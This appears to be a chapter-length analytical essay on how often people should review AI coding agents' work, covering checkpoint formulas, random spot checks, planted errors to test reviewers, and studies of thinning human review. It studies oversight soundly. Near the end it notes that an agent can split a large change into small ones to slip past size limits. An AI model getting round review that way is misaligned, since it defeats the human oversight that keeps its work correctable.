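Stopping an agent too often wastes the reviewer's time, but if it runs too long between reviews, more of its work may have to be discarded after a mistake. Long calculations on large computers involve a similar tradeoff. They periodically save their state so that they can restart from the last save after a crash, but each save takes time. *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (Young, 1974) gives a formula for how often to save, which adapts easily to agents.

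Suppose that each review takes *C* minutes and that the agent makes a serious error every *M* minutes on average. If it stops every *T* minutes, review takes *C*/*T* minutes for each minute the agent works. An error occurs on average halfway between two checkpoints, so the agent spends about *T*/2 minutes building on it before the reviewer finds it. The total time lost for each minute of the agent's work is then

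$$W(T) = \frac{C}{T} + \frac{T}{2M}$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives the interval that loses the least time:

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{2CM}, \qquad \frac{C}{T^{*}} = \sqrt{\frac{C}{2M}}$$

If a review takes 10 minutes and the agent makes one serious error every eight hours (480 minutes), the agent should stop for review about every 98 minutes. The review ratio here is review time divided by the agent's running time.

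| Time between serious errors | Best interval | Review ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 49 minutes | 20% |
| 8 hours | 98 minutes | 10% |
| 32 hours | 196 minutes | 5% |

When errors become a quarter as frequent, the interval doubles and the review ratio halves. A team therefore has a reason to reduce review as its agents improve, but more slowly than the error rate falls.

The estimate of *M* doesn't have to be precise. In the middle row, stopping twice as often or half as often as recommended increases the lost time by only a quarter. Restarting an agent also takes time. *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2015) summarises a refinement by Daly that replaces *M* with *M* plus the restart time. If it takes half an hour to explain the mistake to the agent and restart it, the best interval rises from 98 to 101 minutes. Both versions assume that errors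 are much further apart than checkpoints, so the two-hour row is only a rough guide.

Two other assumptions matter more. The first is that every review catches every error made since the last one. If reviewers catch a share *c* of the errors at each checkpoint, an error survives on average for another (1 − *c*)/*c* intervals, and the best interval becomes

$$T^{*} = \sqrt{\frac{CM}{1/c - 1/2}}$$

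At a catch rate of one half, the interval falls from 98 minutes to 57. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes each review has an independent chance of catching the error. A reviewer who has misunderstood the task will probably miss it every time.

The formula also gives a minute of the reviewer's time the same cost as a minute of the agent's. If the reviewer's minute costs ten times as much, the interval grows by a factor of √10, to about 310 minutes, and the review ratio falls to 3%. Someone who considers only the computing bill will therefore want very few checkpoints. But the agent's lost hours can also delay a release or hold up other people's work, so they can cost more than the computing bill shows.

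Saving a computer's state takes roughly the same time however long it has been running, but reviewing three hours of work takes longer than reviewing one. If each review takes a fixed time to get oriented plus reading time proportional to the new work, only the fixed part affects the best interval, because the total reading time is the same however often the agent stops. With five minutes of orientation and an *M* of 480 minutes, the agent should stop every 69 minutes, and the review ratio will be about 7% plus the share spent reading. The 10% in the table therefore isn't a general recommendation for review time.

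Frequent stops can also make reviewers reread the same work. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that when they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to recheck all of its code because it might have changed other parts. Software that reliably marks what has changed since the last approval would reduce the review time at each stop.

The formula counts only wasted work, so it can't be used to decide when an agent should stop before an action that nobody can undo. An agent should stop before sending a payment, even if its last checkpoint was five minutes ago. Magentic-UI's users similarly wanted to approve payments and emails, but half of them saw no need to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

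### What a sample can reveal

Some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study also skimmed the agent's summary or the names of its functions for anything odd, which one of them called "spot checks". In a proper spot check, the reviewer instead examines a few items thoroughly and ignores the rest. If the team picks those few at random, it can also estimate how often the agent fails.

Suppose a share *f* of items are failures. The chance that *n* random items are all good is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so to see at least one failure with probability *q*, a team needs

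$$n = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-f)}$$

checks. If reviewers catch only half of the failures they examine, *f* has to be halved in the formula. For a 90% chance of finding at least one failure, the numbers are:

| Failure rate | Checks if reviewers catch every failure | Checks if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,605 |

A team that examines 45 random items and finds no failures can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below 5%. If its reviewers miss half of all failures, it can only conclude that the rate is below 10%. Bodkin and colleagues argue that sampling can detect systematic failures with modest overhead. The first row of the table supports this, but the last row shows that it isn't true of rare failures.

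Spot checks can reveal failures without stopping most of them. If 5% of the 1,300 agent-produced pull requests that Stripe merges each week were bad, that would be 65 bad ones. A random sample of 45 pull requests would contain about two of them on average, and more than 60 would go through. The sample is still valuable if it leads the team to correct the agent's instructions, which could prevent many of the following week's failures. But an approval based on sampling fails the detection test for any item outside the sample.

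Sampling may also deter careless approval if developers know how likely their work is to be sampled. A developer who approves 20 of those 1,300 pull requests each week without reading them has about an even chance that at least one will be in the sample. However, the evidence on whether accountability makes people check more is mixed. A sampled pull request also exposes the developer only if it turns out to be bad or the review log shows that they never opened the files, which weakens the deterrent.

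### Many quick looks or a few long ones

A quick look at every item may catch more faults than a thorough review of a few. In the earlier model of detection, a reviewer finds faults fastest in the first minutes on an item, so moving on to the next one can be better than continuing to look.

In this example, a reviewer has one hour and 60 items, each with a probability *p* of containing a fault. As before, τ is 20 minutes and the reviewer could recognise 80% of faults. The table compares three ways of spending the hour, first if the reviewer can start finding faults at once, and then if each item takes five minutes to understand.

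| Use of the hour | Faults found, no time needed to understand | Faults found, five minutes needed per item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute on each of 60 items | 2.3*p* | 0 |
| 10 minutes on each of 6 items | 1.9*p* | 1.1*p* |
| 20 minutes on each of 3 items | 1.5*p* | 1.3*p* |

If the reviewer needs no time to understand each item, spreading the hour across many items finds about 50% more faults than concentrating it on a few. This may be true of a list of similar refunds, where an odd one stands out. If each item takes five minutes to understand, one-minute reviews find nothing, and examining three or four items works best. Pull requests are usually closer to the second case.

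Neither approach filters out faults well. At a base rate of 5%, the 60 items contain three faults on average. A reviewer who spreads each hour across all 60 items finds one fault every eight or nine hours, and one who examines three items an hour and needs orientation finds one every 16 hours. An hour is too little time to check 60 substantial pieces of work. With the longer reviews, the reviewer at least learns something about why the agent fails.

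A team can find more faults by reviewing the items most likely to have them. If code that handles payments fails four times as often as the average item, reviewing three payment changes will find about four times as many faults as reviewing three random items of the same size. However, that sample would greatly overstate the agent's overall failure rate, so the team would still need some random checks to estimate it.

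### Fake guns in real luggage

In this example, even a 20-minute review catches only 42% of faults, because five of those minutes go to getting oriented. A team that doesn't know this catch rate will underestimate the agent's failure rate by more than half. The team can estimate the catch rate by seeding the work with known errors and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers catch 42% of the seeded errors and find faults in 3% of a random sample, the true failure rate is probably around 7%.

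Airports measure how well baggage screeners detect threats during ordinary shifts. Software known as threat image projection inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and displays a message if the screener misses it.

*Adaptive computer-based training increases on the job performance of X-ray screeners* (Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter, 2007) used these images to test a training programme. After the training, screeners detected more of the projected threats at work, including kinds of object the training had not covered. A classroom test alone couldn't have shown that the improvement carried over to the job.

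Scores for individual screeners are harder to interpret. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance*, recommend pooling many results and using a large, representative library of threats. The scores also depend on how difficult the images are, since a knife seen edge-on in a crowded bag is much harder to spot than a knife lying flat in an empty bag.

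Projected images test only the person looking at the screen. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got fake explosives or weapons past US airport security in 67 of 70 tests. Some of those failures involved body searches, which projected images can't test. The investigators knew the system's weaknesses, so the results don't measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. The equivalent of an undercover test for an agent's work would be to send a faulty change through the whole approval process, including the automated tests, and see whether anything stops it.

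### Testing the people who approve agents' work

In 2026, Hsu et al. and Mitchell et al. both proposed planting errors to test the people who oversee agents. Mitchell et al. call these errors "canaries" and suggest that someone who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained.

Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was in effect a large test of reviewers using planted errors, but each tester saw only one planted command, so it could measure only the group's overall catch rate. Ten planted errors per reviewer would still give only a rough estimate of each person's rate, since a reviewer who catches 7 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

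If *c* is the catch rate and *e* is the acceptable margin of error, an approximate 95% interval requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, c(1-c)}{e^2}$$

planted errors. To measure a catch rate of about 70% to within ten percentage points, a team needs 81. At one planted error per working day, that takes 16 weeks for a single reviewer but only about four days for a team of 20 whose results are pooled. Judging individuals this way is therefore slow, and their catch rate may change in the meantime.

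Planting a fault in a pull request takes more work than changing the text of a permission prompt, because someone has to write a convincing fault and make sure it never reaches customers. Placing the fault in a real pull request saves review time, since the reviewer had to read the rest of the change anyway. Reviewing 81 separate fake pull requests at 20 minutes each would take 27 hours.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the results in performance reviews. Reviewers would then have a reason to learn to recognise planted errors, which is a different skill from finding real ones. They might look for code in a slightly different style, or reject anything that seems odd.

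A seeded test could also settle what the 39% rejection rate for plans means. In a random selection of sessions, Anthropic could add a harmful step that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting the backups, to the plan shown to the user. If users rejected altered and unaltered plans at the same 39% rate, they would be expressing preferences without noticing the danger. If they rejected nearly all of the altered plans, plan approval would deserve much more trust than permission prompts do.

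## What happens when human review thins out?

Teams often don't decide in advance where their agents should stop or which work to sample, and review thins out because the agents produce more than the reviewers can handle. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows this process at one company for over two years.

### A company that set out to double its output

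The company sells business software and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each merged per month. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but the company-wide figures below come from the 564 developers who were active in at least three months.

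The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. There were also more developers, so the total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. Human review became less common and automated review took over much of the work:

| Pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
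|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Nobody recorded active review time, but the growth figures allow a rough calculation. If each reviewer's hours stayed fixed, the time available per pull request would fall to

$$\frac{1.5}{3.1} \approx 48\%$$

of its earlier level. This is a calculation, not a finding, and it spreads the hours over every pull request, including those that no person reviewed. If only the ones with a human review count, the figure is about 63%. But the median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so on one of typical size the reviewer would have only about 36% as much time per line. The hours may not have stayed fixed either, since developers worked about one more day a month by the end.

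The same percentages can be turned into numbers of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 by April 2026:

| Human review | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| With a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Silent approval | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, and the increase roughly matches the growth in the number of reviewers. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. These reviewers seem to have left more approvals without comment because they had no time to comment more, rather than because their attention faded, which can also raise an individual's approval rate.

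Reviews with comments didn't get faster either. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received such a review took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company kept up by letting more work bypass the review queue, and late in the period it began to approve some pull requests automatically after an AI review.

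### Why reversals and quick fixes stayed flat

If human reviewers had been catching many faults, we would expect more problems after they stepped back. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests reversing an earlier change fell slightly. They also found that, after adjusting for how busy developers were, developers were no more likely to need a quick bug fix after an AI-written pull request than after other pull requests.

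Much of the lost review may have added little. A reviewer who approves without comment after a few seconds is unlikely to have caught anything, and an AI reviewer that reads every line could be an improvement.

The flat figures don't establish this, though, because other things changed at the same time. AI reviewers went from covering a fifth of pull requests to most, and they may have caught the faults that people used to catch. The company's developers also gained access to better models, which may have made fewer mistakes. Either change could have offset any harm from thinner human review.

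The test of follow-up fixes is weaker still. It compares pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-written with others by the same author in the same month. It shows that AI-written code needed no more quick fixes than other code, but both kinds were equally likely to get a human review, so it can't show what happened when review of both became thinner. It also counts any bug fix the author opened in the same repository within one or two weeks, even if the fix concerned different files.

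One result points the other way. The researchers estimate that AI use raised bug fixes per developer 2.6 times and pull requests overall 1.8 times. The extra fixes could be repairs to old faults that developers finally had time for, or to new ones. Without the company's bug reports, the researchers couldn't tell which.

A moderate loss of quality could also be too small to show up in reversals. The share of pull requests with a human comment fell by 18 percentage points. Suppose that 5% of pull requests contain a serious fault, and that a reviewer who writes comments would have caught half of them. The extra faults that get through are then

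$$0.18 \times 0.05 \times 0.5 = 0.45\%$$

of pull requests, or 4.5 in every 1,000. If developers reverse one in five of those, reversals rise by about one per 1,000, which would be hard to see in a monthly chart. But at 7,000 pull requests a month, the study's average, the company would be taking on about 30 more serious faults every month.

Some harm also takes longer than two weeks to appear. A security flaw may do nothing until an attacker finds it, and developers may not realize that nobody understands a system until they have to change it quickly. He and colleagues therefore claim only to have evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

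### Defects that appear after merging

*Who Finishes the Job?*, an independent study by Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), compared agents' pull requests in open-source projects with human ones merged over the same months of 2025. It looked for later pull requests that repaired a specific fault in an earlier one, and used an AI model, checked against human judges, to confirm each repair. Within 30 days, 3.7% of the agents' pull requests needed a confirmed fix, compared with 2.3% of the human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests (95% interval 1.10 to 2.39).

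Thin review could be one reason. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research by Duma and colleagues in which 61% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review. But the agents may have made more mistakes, and today's agents are much better. Agents also make repairs easy. The agent that wrote the faulty code opened 70% of the confirmed fixes, so teams may have fixed small problems they would otherwise have left alone.

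The pull requests that later needed fixing looked much like the others when they were merged, except that they had more commits, the saved steps in which an author builds up a change. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix. A team that can read only some of its agents' work could start with the pull requests that have the most commits.

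*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026), which followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days, reports a more favourable result: none of five coding agents created more maintenance work per line than people did. Teams reversed pull requests from OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, and those from Cognition's Devin about 1.3 times as often. The reversal rates for the other three agents were no different from the human rate.

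The two studies' results for Codex differ. Of the five agents that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues examined, Codex needed confirmed fixes most often, after 5.5% of its pull requests. The samples differ, but an agent can have both few reversals and many fixes. Developers who find a small fault usually repair it and keep the rest of the change, so a company that tracks only reversals could miss most of its agents' mistakes.

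Some problems stay in the code unfixed. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents. Most of the new problems it flagged were poor structure or style. Bugs were less common but often severe, so a merge didn't reliably mean the code was good. The sample contains only agents' work, so it doesn't show whether people's fixes would have been better. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which 23% of the problems that agents had introduced were still in the latest version of the project.

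The best figures on incidents in running systems come from a company's report on its own product. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes RADAR, which reviews and merges changes without a person if they pass its rules, a risk score, an AI review and automated tests. Meta has merged hundreds of thousands of changes this way. It reversed them a third as often as other changes, and their rate of apparent production incidents was one-fiftieth that of other changes.

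Those ratios mostly reflect which changes qualify. RADAR sends risky changes to people, so the changes it handles alone should cause fewer problems even if its reviews are worse than a person's. Meta also raised the risk limit from the 25th percentile to the 50th and reports no loss of safety, which is more informative than the ratios. To find out what human review adds, Meta could send a random half of the eligible changes to human reviewers as well and count the incidents in each half.

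### Fewer comments per line in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits, also measured human review in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026. The table leaves out accounts that submit pull requests in bulk, and its last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

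| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no AI use detected | June 2026, AI use detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged pull requests with a human review | 77% | 79% | 71% |
| Human comments per 1,000 lines reviewed | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Lines per reviewed pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Human comments per reviewed pull request | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, partly because pull requests got longer. Comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, but that probably understates the decline in review, because a reviewer who reads a longer change just as carefully should usually find more to say about it.

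Neither figure measures attention directly. The line counts include program-generated files, which nobody needs to read closely. AI reviewers may have raised the small points that people used to raise. Cleaner code also needs fewer comments, and a reviewer who reads every line and finds nothing wrong leaves none. The split by AI use is imprecise too, because the researchers could detect AI use only when it left a trace, such as a label in a commit. Comments fell almost as much where they detected no AI use, perhaps because AI wrote much of that code as well.

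The bulk accounts show a clearer loss of human review. Bodkin and colleagues identified 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter. These accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from 5% in early 2024 to 15% in June 2026, while people went from reviewing about half of their pull requests to a fifth. They account for nearly all of the drop in human review across these projects, from 76% of merged pull requests to 68%. Some of that change comes from new projects entering the data. In projects that were active throughout, people still reviewed 44% of the bulk accounts' pull requests in June 2026.

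Elsewhere, human review of agents' work has become more common. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that in a sample of public projects, the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to nearly the rate for human pull requests, about 14%, by early 2026. But much of that review was not independent. For 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who assigned the agent the work, while 22% of human pull requests were examined only by their author. Whether agents' code gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author.

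### What reviewers say about their work

In July and August 2026, Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company, apparently Microsoft, where three of the four researchers work. Most already had trouble keeping up with review, and 56% said it had become harder since AI began writing code, while 22% said it had become easier. The questions about change over time went to a subset of about 240 to 320 people. Only 9% of those invited to take the survey responded, and people with strong complaints may have been more likely to do so.

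Their work has moved away from checking lines of code. Seventy-one percent said they now focus more on matters such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half spend more effort checking that a pull request solves the right problem. Some interviewees welcomed this change because AI tools now catch minor faults, leaving them free to think about design.

Others had less of a choice. Among those surveyed, 47% said they now more often review less thoroughly than they want to, and 19% said they do so less often. Half said authors were more often unable to explain their own changes. "They want an approval, they don't want a review," one developer said of colleagues in a hurry. A reviewer who considers only the design is also poorly placed to notice subtly wrong code, which 40% said they now see more often and 26% said they see less often.

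AI review doesn't seem to have saved developers enough time to make their review workload manageable. Of the developers surveyed, 82% had used AI for reviewing, and most of them said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet developers who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. The most likely explanation is that overloaded reviewers turn to AI for help. One developer, for example, built a review agent after realising that reviews could fill an eight-hour day. Such reviewers might be even further behind without AI, so the survey doesn't show that AI review is useless.

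AI review also raised a new worry. Nearly half of those asked said that after relying on AI, they feared at least half the time that their own review had been insufficient. Developers suggested remedies for most of the other problems with AI review, but none for this one.

### The remedies reviewers prefer

Newman and colleagues also asked which changes to the way a team works had helped most. Developers could name two.

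| Remedy | Had used it or seen it used | Put it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Authors review their own change before submitting it | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain the intent and the decisions behind the change | 36% | 26% |
| The team writes down unwritten knowledge about the code | 40% | 19% |
| Managers encourage or reward reviewing | 27% | 16% |
| Authors finish the change before asking for a review | 41% | 15% |
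| The system blocks very large or complex changes | 18% | 11% |
| The company assigns more people or hours to review | 31% | 11% |
| The company offers training in code review | 12% | 10% |

The ranking favours well-known remedies. Training comes last in this table, but nearly as many people put it in their top two as had come across it. The answers are also opinions, and nobody measured whether any of these remedies led reviewers to catch more faults.

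Still, extra people or hours did strikingly worse than help from the author. Reviewers do use extra time, though. When the survey asked what they did themselves to cope, allowing more time for review tied for first place with being selective about what to read in a pull request. But if the author hasn't explained a change, the reviewer spends much of any extra time getting oriented. A good explanation could shorten that without adding reviewers.

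Such explanations are only as good as the author's understanding. A developer who hasn't read the agent's code can still submit a pull request that looks well prepared, by having the agent write the explanation and running an AI review first. A wrong explanation may leave the reviewer worse off than no explanation. A team could ask authors to write down what they want before the agent starts, so the reviewer can compare the code with that instead of with the agent's account of what it did.

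Blocking large changes comes closest to the argument for limiting agents' output to what people can understand. Few developers had seen a team try it, but about 60% as many put it in their top two. It would be easy to get around, since an agent can split one change of 2,000 lines into ten of 200. The reviewer then has just as much to read and also has to work out how the pieces fit together.
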